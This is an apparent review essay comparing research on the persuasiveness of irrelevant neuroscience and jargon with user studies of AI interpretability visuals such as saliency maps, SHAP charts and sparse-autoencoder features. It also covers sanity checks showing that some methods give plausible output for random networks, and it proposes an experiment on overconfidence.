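| Circular, technical | 5.71 | 5.32 | 4.80 |

Technical terms made circular explanations seem better (*d* between 0.2 and 0.3) and good ones seem slightly worse. Silas and colleagues call the second result "repellent disdain". They suggest that months of pandemic news had turned ordinary readers into something like experts. Or the terms may have distracted people from the content, which would hurt a good explanation and help a bad one. A third possibility is clumsy writing. In the technical version of one good explanation, "a harmless form of the virus" became "a harmless form of the virus from the microorganism". But the pattern also appeared with a second set of texts, so this one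 phrase can't be the whole reason.

A good explanation made people somewhat more willing to get vaccinated than a circular one did, but technical language had no direct effect on their intentions. Silas and colleagues nevertheless argue that it had an indirect effect, by changing people's opinion of the explanation, which in turn changed their intentions. They estimate this effect at 0.08 points for circular explanations. The analysis was exploratory, and participants stated their intentions before they rated the explanations, so people who had just said that the text made them keener on vaccination may have rated it highly for that reason. As in the neuroscience experiments, technical language changed satisfaction more clearly than decisions.

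### Which additions work

Looking scientific is not enough to make an addition persuasive. The bar charts did not work reliably, and neither did the irrelevant genetics and mathematics that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added to psychological explanations. Eriksson's equation is the best evidence that looking scientific persuades, but it came with a plain-English claim that the researchers had developed a model, which may itself have persuaded readers.

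Ease of processing explains the effect of the photographs better than it explains the effect of the technical additions. Adding an equation with undefined symbols to an abstract, or the word "subcutaneously" to an explanation, makes the text harder to read, yet both additions raised ratings. Technical terms probably work by seeming to supply something missing, as Cruz and Lombrozo found with jargon. That would also explain why they raised ratings of the circular vaccine explanations but not the good ones.

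The reader's knowledge matters in both cases. An addition seems most likely to persuade people who know enough to connect it to the claim but not enough to check the claim. For example, most people recognise a macadamia nut but don't know which plants it is related to. A brain scan may fail to persuade ordinary readers because they can't connect it to anything, and neuroscientists because they can judge what it shows. But none of these experiments tested this directly by teaching people what a picture meant and then measuring whether it became more persuasive.

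Neuroscience does not look unique in the size of its effect. The equation, the photographs and the vaccine terms added to circular explanations had average effects between 0.2 and 0.3. These are similar to the pooled effect of neuroscience, although the designs and questions differed too much for a precise comparison. Neuroscience was more persuasive than the other sciences in Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' direct comparisons, but perhaps only because it seemed more relevant to behaviour.

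## Experiments on people shown visual explanations of AI models

AI researchers have also run experiments on how people respond to explanations of models. Unlike the psychologists who studied neuroscience explanations, they can run the model and check whether a viewer predicted its behaviour correctly. This makes it easier to compare how well people think they understand a model with how well they actually do.

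### What the pictures show

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an input to show which parts mattered most to the model's answer. If a model identifies the bird in a photograph as a cardinal, the map might be red over the bird's crest. The map is an estimate, because nobody has an independent record of which regions were responsible.

A *feature visualization* is an image made by a computer to activate one unit of a neural network as strongly as possible. The computer starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's response. For a unit that responds to dogs, the result might be a jumble of snouts and fur. The simplest versions of the method produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann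 and colleagues (2020) ask whether these "beautiful visualizations" accurately show what the network responds to.

Researchers can also list the real inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they may first train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the model's activity into a larger number of "features", few of which are active at once. If the sentences that most strongly activate a feature are all about bridges, researchers might label it "bridges". *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier advice to also change the feature and observe what happens, rather than rely on such examples alone.

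A *circuit diagram* shows how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as part of the network's full graph of computations, in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show information passing between them. A diagram of how a language model completes "The opposite of small is" might have arrows from nodes for "small" and "opposite" to a node for "large". As with brain scans, the diagram's appearance depends on choices about how to process the data. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, draws high-scoring nodes larger and low-scoring connections fainter, and lets users adjust the threshold with a slider.

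Several experiments used simpler charts showing how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. A popular tool called SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. For a loan applicant, it might attribute most of a high predicted risk to a missed payment.

### Synthesised images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a network will respond to. They studied groups of units, called feature maps, in Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Participants saw synthesised images that strongly excited a feature map and others that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. For comparison, they also did the task with real photographs as the examples, and with no examples.

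The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs. With no examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. Experts and laypeople did about equally well, though an experiment with 23 people could easily miss a modest difference.

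On questions they answered correctly, people were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, which were the more useful pictures. They disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesised images were, and the average rating was neutral. Some found the synthesised images exhausting to interpret. These results suggest that pictures from inside a network don't impress everyone who sees them.

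Supporters of feature visualization have argued that it isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs can't always do this, since a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would excite the unit more. Anyone who knew what caused the unit's response should have been able to tell which square hid it.

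The researchers recruited 323 people on Mechanical Turk, and their main comparison used five groups of 50. People who saw synthesised images were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs or other kinds of examples did about equally well. The group with no examples was right 60% of the time, about 7 percentage points less, perhaps by guessing that the most prominent object mattered. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts, and they did about equally well with every kind of picture.

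*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared many networks and found that individual units were no easier for people to understand from visual explanations in networks that were larger, newer in design or trained on more data.

These experiments show that a picture can be less informative than an ordinary one even when it seems to come from inside the model. Participants were not judging any claim about the model, so the experiments did not test whether such a picture makes a claim more convincing.

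### Trust in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether a model was right. They ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk, with 50 people in each, using four kinds of explanation. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to "prototypes", which are small patches of the model's training images.

In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Most of the photographs showed birds that only an enthusiast could identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

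| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | Birds | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66% | 63% |
| GradCAM | Everyday objects | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66% | 64% |

On average, participants believed about 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong.

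The study can't establish this, because it had no group without explanations. The researchers had a good reason to leave one out, since with the names hidden, those participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. But people may tend to assume that a computer is right, in which case they might have believed 60% of the wrong predictions even without seeing a heat map. The results do show that the explanations gave people little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

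In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model had classified a bird correctly, people picked the right answer 71% of the time with GradCAM, but only 34% of the time with ProtoTree. When the model had made a mistake, people using GradCAM were right only 26% of the time, so its heat maps barely helped in the cases where a person most needed to overrule the model.

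Participants even had trouble reading the heat maps. BagNet adds up the evidence in each map and chooses the class with the highest total, so its choice is the class whose map has the most red and the least blue. When shown four maps, participants identified BagNet's choice only about half the time for birds it had classified correctly.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not present prototypes the way the models use them, and that people disagree too much about vague concepts for detailed ratings to be reliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because early participants found the full versions overwhelming. The prototype results may therefore be unfair to the models, but these objections don't affect the results for heat maps.

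Although participants performed poorly, they valued the explanations. They said they would accept a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6 percentage points for low-risk uses and 11 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people want explanations even when the explanations are not much use to them.

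### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Professionals may be harder to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person had a high income. Each used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), a model simple enough to chart the effect of each input directly. The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average, so the charts showed a strange jump at that age.

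Only four of the 11 noticed something wrong with the ages, and on average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the study covered. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools and to either real or scrambled charts. They scrambled charts by rearranging the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They preregistered their main comparisons.

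The scrambled charts made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly affect how reasonable the explanations seemed or how ready participants thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts represented.

The lack of an effect on readiness is striking, since the scrambled charts misrepresented the model. But each comparison of real with scrambled charts had about 100 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 but not one of 0.2. We also don't know what participants would have thought without any charts. Some relied on the model's performance figures, and one wrote that "the numbers [for performance metrics] seem good". They might have approved the model just as readily if they had seen only those figures.

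People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and tended to rate the model as less ready. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, but the result resembles the finding that neuroscience text impresses experts less than laypeople.

The tools' reputation also persuaded some users. One of the 11 data scientists reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". So a chart's source, as well as its appearance, can make it more credible, and an experiment that always shows the chart under a well-known name cannot separate the two effects. A later paper by Kaur and colleagues (2024) cites several studies in which both professionals and ordinary users overtrusted or misused interpretability tools.

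### Felt understanding and test scores

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of AI create an illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants, who mostly had no practical experience with AI, saw a table of loan applicants with an AI model's estimate of each person's risk of missing a payment. Cells were red if, according to SHAP, their values raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects.

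Participants explored the table, wrote an explanation of how the model worked, took a test in which they predicted its answers, and then saw their scores. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The online group first saw the predictions without colouring, and the other group did the study by video call with a moderator.

| Stage | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
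|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not tested |
| After exploring the coloured table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Online participants' ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.42 points with the coloured table, then fell by about a point when they learned their test scores. Participants had learned less than they thought, but they still scored above the 1.86 correct answers out of eight expected from guessing, averaging 2.66 online and 2.85 with a moderator.

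The rise is weak evidence that the colours made people feel they understood more. Everyone in the online group saw the plain table first, and a few extra minutes with plain predictions might also have made them more confident. The final drop is clearer, although it could partly reflect disappointment with a hard test. Kim and colleagues saw a similar but smaller drop, from 3.8 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, when they told participants how they had performed.

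Only participants in the group with a moderator felt they understood significantly less after writing an explanation. They spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with under 7 for the online group, so they may have tried harder and found more gaps in what they knew. People in the jargon experiments also became less satisfied with a circular explanation after trying to explain the phenomenon themselves.

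If people misjudge their own understanding, their ratings of an explanation may be a poor guide to its value. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students saw explanations of models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. They rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did", then predicted what the model would do if the researchers changed the input slightly.

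Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for film reviews and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes, so a modest relationship is still possible. Most of the explanations didn't clearly improve predictions. The clearest success was LIME, which lists the most influential inputs with their weights. It improved accuracy by 11 percentage points for incomes but only 1 for film reviews.

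In two online experiments and one in-person study, Gajos, Glassman and their colleagues found that neither people's accuracy at predicting an AI's answers nor their ratings of trust and preference indicated how well they would make decisions with its help. This also limits what we can conclude from the experiments on feature visualizations, since those measured only prediction.

### Explanations without content

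The closest parallel to superfluous neuroscience is an explanation of an AI system that contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, based their experiment on a well-known study of people queuing for a photocopier. In that study, 60% of people let a stranger go first when the stranger gave no reason. When the stranger said "because I have to make copies", which gives almost no information, 93% did, and 94% did when the stranger claimed to be in a rush.

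Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock app that recommended meals. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The participants had to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
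|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These figures are only suggestive because so few people took part. If the explanations made no difference, a gap as large as four salads to none would still appear about 9% of the time. Also, one of the explanations meant to be empty told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". People who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

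A more recent experiment put irrelevant text beside an informative display. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants used a model's inputs, SHAP values and performance figures to judge how large the error in its prediction was. Some also saw a language model's description of that prediction, and others saw a description of a different prediction.

Neither description significantly changed accuracy, which was 45% without text, 48% with the right text and 46% with the wrong text. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, and rose to 3.95 with the right text (*p* = 0.002) and 3.90 with the wrong text (*p* = 0.051). The first increase was significant and the second just short of significance, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. We would expect this if the mere presence of an explanation makes people more confident, but the increases were small.

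Other experiments found that explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared informative explanations, random ones and none. Explanations did not increase reported trust in any condition, and they reduced it for the most accurate model. People distrusted the worst model whichever explanation they saw. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's actions also lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complicated.

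In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had participants use an image classifier that explained each decision. When the explanations made less sense to them, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. Kaur and colleagues' scrambled charts likewise reduced confidence in the model. An uninformative picture therefore seems likely to increase trust only if it looks plausible.

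Little evidence suggests that pictures persuade more than other formats. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visual displays and ordinary language as explanations of a system that chooses which settings to try next. Trust scores were higher with all three formats than in a baseline phase. Five of the six components of trust rose with rules, three with visual displays and one with language. Familiarity with the system also rose, so some of the increase may have come from practice.

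*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. It also describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even when those decisions were wrong. Unlike HIVE's, this result shows a change in how often people accepted wrong answers. But the explanations accompanied actual recommendations, so we can't infer from it what effect an uninformative picture would have.

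### The comparison nobody seems to have made

An experimenter could measure an AI counterpart of the brain-image effect by showing everyone the same claim about a model and giving only some of them a mechanistic-looking picture that adds no evidence. Non-exhaustive searches found no such experiment. The closest study of visual explanations is by Kaur and colleagues, whose participants judged a model with either real or scrambled charts. But everyone saw charts, and the scrambled ones contained false information rather than none. Eiband and colleagues included a group without explanations, but their empty explanations were text.

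Recent work has not filled the gap. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated heat maps from three versions of an image classifier. They said whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. These students are the right people to ask about how researchers respond to such pictures. However, every decision came with a heat map, so the ratings can show which maps the students preferred but not whether having a map raised their trust.

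The same searches found no experiments that measured how people respond to circuit diagrams or to features from sparse autoencoders, the pictures most typical of current interpretability research. Researchers increasingly use language models to interpret these features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the laborious task of labelling features in circuit diagrams. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a scoring method in which a language model reads examples that activate a feature, describes what they have in common and predicts which new passages will activate it. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score. This resembles the task Borowski and colleagues gave to people, but it can't measure whether a list of examples or a diagram makes a human reader too confident.

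## Whether the neuroscience record supports a warning about interpretability visuals

The case for a warning about interpretability visuals is an argument by analogy with four premises: irrelevant content about mechanisms makes people more confident in an explanation, pictures have this effect as well as words, the audience for interpretability research is susceptible to it, and interpretability visuals can look explanatory without explaining anything. If all four are true, some of these visuals probably make people more confident in claims about AI models than the evidence warrants.

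### Words, pictures and confidence

Irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings of explanations, but the size of the effect depends on what people are asked to rate. In experiments where each person saw one version, it raised satisfaction and felt understanding by an average of 0.28 standard deviations and agreement by only 0.09. A warning about overconfidence concerns what people believe, so the smaller figure seems more relevant. A circuit diagram does little harm if a researcher enjoys it but still doubts the claim beside it.

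In interpretability, however, satisfaction and belief are harder to separate. Participants in the satisfaction experiments usually had to take a psychological finding as given and judge an explanation of it. Similarly, interpretability researchers tend to know what the model did and disagree about the explanation. Someone who rates an explanation as good may well think it is correct, although those experiments didn't measure this.

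The evidence that pictures persuade readers is much weaker. A brain scan barely raised agreement in the pooled data from Michael and colleagues, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that it added almost nothing to an explanation that already mentioned the brain. We should therefore expect a decorative diagram to add little to a text that already describes a model's inner workings.

But readers may find a circuit diagram easier than a brain scan to connect to something familiar. Its nodes often have labels in ordinary words, and a reader who follows the arrows from "small" and "opposite" to "large" is more or less reading a sentence about causes. The diagram might therefore affect readers more as the neuroscience text did than as the scans did. This is a guess, because the picture experiments used scans, charts and photographs, not circuit diagrams.

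### Experts inside and outside their field

Expertise may not protect interpretability researchers as well as the 2008 study suggests. The experts in that study gave no extra credit for irrelevant neuroscience, but this protection seems to be confined to people's own field. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, scientists from other fields were still drawn to irrelevant neuroscience.

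People who study neural networks have the training to read interpretability research, but others read it too. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the organisations that have advanced mechanistic interpretability, and notes its importance for AI safety. Those who want explanations of AI systems range from developers to end users, and Rabiza suggests that mechanistic explanations at a suitable level of detail could also help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act.

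Rabiza also argues that understanding a mechanistic explanation probably takes some technical skill with AI, and calls for research on how different audiences comprehend such explanations. A manager or regulator judging whether a model is safe may see the same diagram as the researchers but lack that skill. If the neuroscience results carry over, these readers are more easily swayed by the diagram than specialists are.

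### Heat maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps made by several popular methods depend on what a network has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random ones, starting near the output and working back in 17 stages until nothing learned remained. At each stage, they drew a new heat map for the same photograph. If the map explained the network's decision, it should have changed a great deal, because the network could no longer make that decision.

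GradCAM maps passed the test by changing when the network's weights were randomized, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the model's answer is to each pixel. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

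Other methods gave mixed results. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible in the map after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer had anything to do with the original. One of these methods multiplies the value of each pixel, *x*, by the gradient at that pixel, *g*:

map value = *x* × *g*

Where *x* is zero, the map is blank, whatever the model has learned. For a white digit on a black background, the map is therefore blank around the digit and speckled inside it, even if the gradients are pure noise. A viewer who sees the digit in the map may conclude that the model relied on it.

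Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people may fall into confirmation bias if they take highlighted edges as an explanation. For example, highlighting a bird's edges marks the bird, which is where people expect a bird classifier to look.

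*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes other researchers' objection that the test's results depend on the images. If a photograph shows a single object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight that object. The critics made images that combined several objects or parts of objects, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful on other images. But someone looking at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph could still be seeing a map from a random network without knowing it.

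*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adds that numerical measures sometimes distinguished the maps made before randomisation from those made after, even when they looked very similar. In those cases, the maps contained information about the model that viewers couldn't see.

### Features from random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features. They took Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, for each one, trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the normal version and of versions with random weights.

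A separate language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The more accurate its judgments, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

In the largest model the researchers tested, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's usual input with fresh random noise, so the scoring was not simply too generous. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones.

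The descriptions of the random features may have been accurate, since many of these features responded to only one word or a few. If a feature in a random network responds only to the word "bridge", then "bridge" is an accurate label, even though the model has not learned anything about bridges. Such features can arise because each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random weights can preserve the differences between these lists. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, which suggests that they represented something more abstract, but the average scores did not reflect this difference.

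Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't establish that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect something the model has learned. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They used a language model as the judge, so we don't know what people would have concluded from the same examples.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal in 8,064 voxels during the photographs with that during rest. Sixteen voxels showed a significant difference at *p* < 0.001, including a cluster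 in the salmon's brain cavity.

At that threshold, about eight of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance. Researchers routinely blur neighbouring voxels, which tends to make chance results clump, so noise can look like an active region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no significant voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

In a journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how often neuroscientists made such corrections. Of 260 fMRI studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage*, 193 (74%) had made them, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. About a quarter of the studies in a specialist journal therefore risked reporting noise as brain activity, in the same year that experts proved resistant to irrelevant sentences about the brain. Expertise may protect people from an irrelevant addition but not from errors in the tools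 they use every day. If so, interpretability researchers would be at more risk from a faulty method than from a decorative picture.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for cases where researchers run a full analysis on a system they know contains no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its main example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it sentences from film reviews and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether each review was positive. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

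The proposed remedy is to compare a trained network with random networks instead of with chance. A researcher first analyses the trained network and records a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then repeats the analysis on *B* copies of the network with random weights, and counts the copies that score at least as high. If that number is *k*, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

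If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of information, with 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe had to read | Trained model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
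| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | Better in every layer | Not significantly better in any layer |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | Better in every layer | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia (160 million parameters) | Better in every layer | Better by the final layers |

The last result shows that a trained network can pass the test. The lists of numbers that represent place names at the input already predicted location fairly well (*R*² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Random layers lost some of this information (*R*² of about 0.38). The trained layers did better, so the model had learned to represent location in a way that its input alone didn't account for.

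A network that fails the test may still contain the information. BERT's early layers, for example, contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the input words, so researchers would be wrong to credit the network with working that part out.

A claim can also pass the test and still be wrong. Networks often contain several routes to the same answer, so researchers can find incompatible circuits that explain a behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem *non-identifiability* and considers it more serious than false alarms from random networks. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. A reader who sees a single diagram cannot tell how many others would have fitted.

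### From misleading to persuasive

These results are good evidence that an interpretability picture can look like an explanation without being one, but not that such pictures persuade anyone. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with one another, Heap and colleagues used a language model as their judge, and the BERT experiments measured the accuracy of probes. None of the researchers asked people what they believed. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake some maps from a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones, but they didn't test this with any analysts.

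The salmon scan looked like a picture of brain activity, but it was unlikely to convince anyone that the salmon was thinking, because viewers knew the fish was dead. People who see a misleading picture of an AI model may also have reasons to doubt it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, for example, scrambled charts made people less confident that a model was reasonable.

Some indirect evidence suggests that misleading heat maps persuaded researchers. Adebayo and colleagues write that some of the methods that failed were widely deployed, and that visual appeal often guided the development of heat maps. If researchers keep the methods whose pictures look right, misleading pictures can spread even if each one has little effect on anyone. But researchers may also have chosen these methods because they were convenient or because others used them.

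### Where the analogy breaks down

The brain scans in the psychology experiments were meant to add no evidence, whereas an interpretability figure is often the evidence itself. If a heat map really shows that a model relied on the snow behind a husky, readers should become more confident that it did. Experiments on superfluous content can't establish whether they become too confident, which is a good reason not to apply the neuroscience effect sizes directly to interpretability. But a faulty interpretability figure could mislead readers more than a decorative image could, because they have more reason to trust a figure they take for evidence.

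Researchers who make interpretability figures also view them. They know about processing choices that other viewers can't see, such as the threshold that removed most of the arrows from a diagram, and this should make them more careful. But they also choose which figure to keep, and they may stop looking once they find one that fits their hypothesis. The psychology experiments provide no evidence about these effects, because their participants didn't make the pictures they judged.

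Authors can protect themselves with checks that don't depend on how a figure looks. Rabiza describes a study by Cammarata and colleagues (2021) of how Inception V1 detects curves. After working out the circuit and drawing a schematic of it, they set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design. The artificial curve detectors responded much like the originals. This is far better evidence than the schematic alone, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

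The text around an interpretability figure is usually mechanistic too. Rabiza notes that scientists often present mechanisms as diagrams accompanied by text. McCabe and Castel's articles were all about the brain, and the picture turned out to add very little. So a warning about the visuals alone may be misdirected. If mechanistic content makes readers overconfident, most of the effect may come from the words, and removing the figure would not help much. Testing this would require comparing a mechanistic account of a model with a plain description of its behaviour, both without pictures.

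### The missing experiment

A direct test would need claims about AI models that the experimenters know to be true or false, which they could get by building the models themselves. For example, they could train one classifier on photographs in which huskies always appear in snow and another on photographs in which the background varies. The claim "this model recognises huskies by the snow" should be true of the first and false of the second, and the experimenters could check this by removing the snow and seeing how each model responds. For claims about circuits, they could set a network's weights by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did, so that they know what each part does.

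The participants would be researchers who work with neural networks. They would all read the same claims, half of them true, with the same short text about each model. One group would see no visual, another would see a real visual made from the model, and a third would see one made by the same method from a copy of the model with random weights. Each person would stay in one group throughout, so that nobody could compare the real visuals with the random ones.

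The experimenters would measure three things:

- **Satisfaction:** how good the explanation is, from 1 to 7.
- **Stated probability:** how likely the claim is to be true, from 0% to 100%.
- **Predictive accuracy:** how often the participant correctly predicts what the model will do with a changed input, such as a husky on grass.

If the random visual raises people's satisfaction but not the probability they assign to a claim, the result would resemble the neuroscience record. If it raises the probability they assign to true and false claims alike, it makes them more confident but no better informed. A useful real visual should lead people to assign higher probabilities to true claims and lower ones to false claims, and to make better predictions.

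The experimenters could score each stated probability by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true or from 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose people give every claim a probability of 60% without a visual and 70% with a random one. Their average score improves from 0.16 to 0.09 for true claims but worsens from 0.36 to 0.49 for false claims. If half the claims are true, the overall average worsens from 0.26 to 0.29.

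Participants who believe that the random visual came from the trained model have been given false evidence, and it may be reasonable for them to trust it. The experiment would then measure how much a faulty figure can mislead people, but not whether they give credit to a picture that they could see is irrelevant. A fourth group could see the same picture with a caption stating that it came from a random network. If these people are still more confident than those who saw no visual, that would be the closest equivalent of the brain-image effect.

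The earlier sample-size rule, about 15.7 / *d*² people per group, shows how many people such an experiment needs:

| If the effect is as large as that of neuroscience on | *d* | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or felt understanding | 0.28 | 200 | 600 |
| Agreement | 0.09 | 1,940 | 5,800 |

Finding 600 suitable researchers would be difficult, and finding 5,800 may be impossible. But these figures assume one rating per person, and averaging several ratings from each person would reduce the noise. If each person judges eight claims, and their ratings of different claims correlate at 0.3, the number needed falls by about 61%, to roughly 750 per group for the smaller effect. The experimenters should draw the claims from a large pool, since results in the neuroscience experiments varied a lot depending on which findings were used.

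A smaller experiment could still miss an effect that matters. With 200 people per group and one rating each, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. If the estimate were zero, an effect of 0.28 would be unlikely, but one of 0.09 would still be possible. The experimenters should therefore preregister what size of effect on stated probability they would consider too small to worry about.
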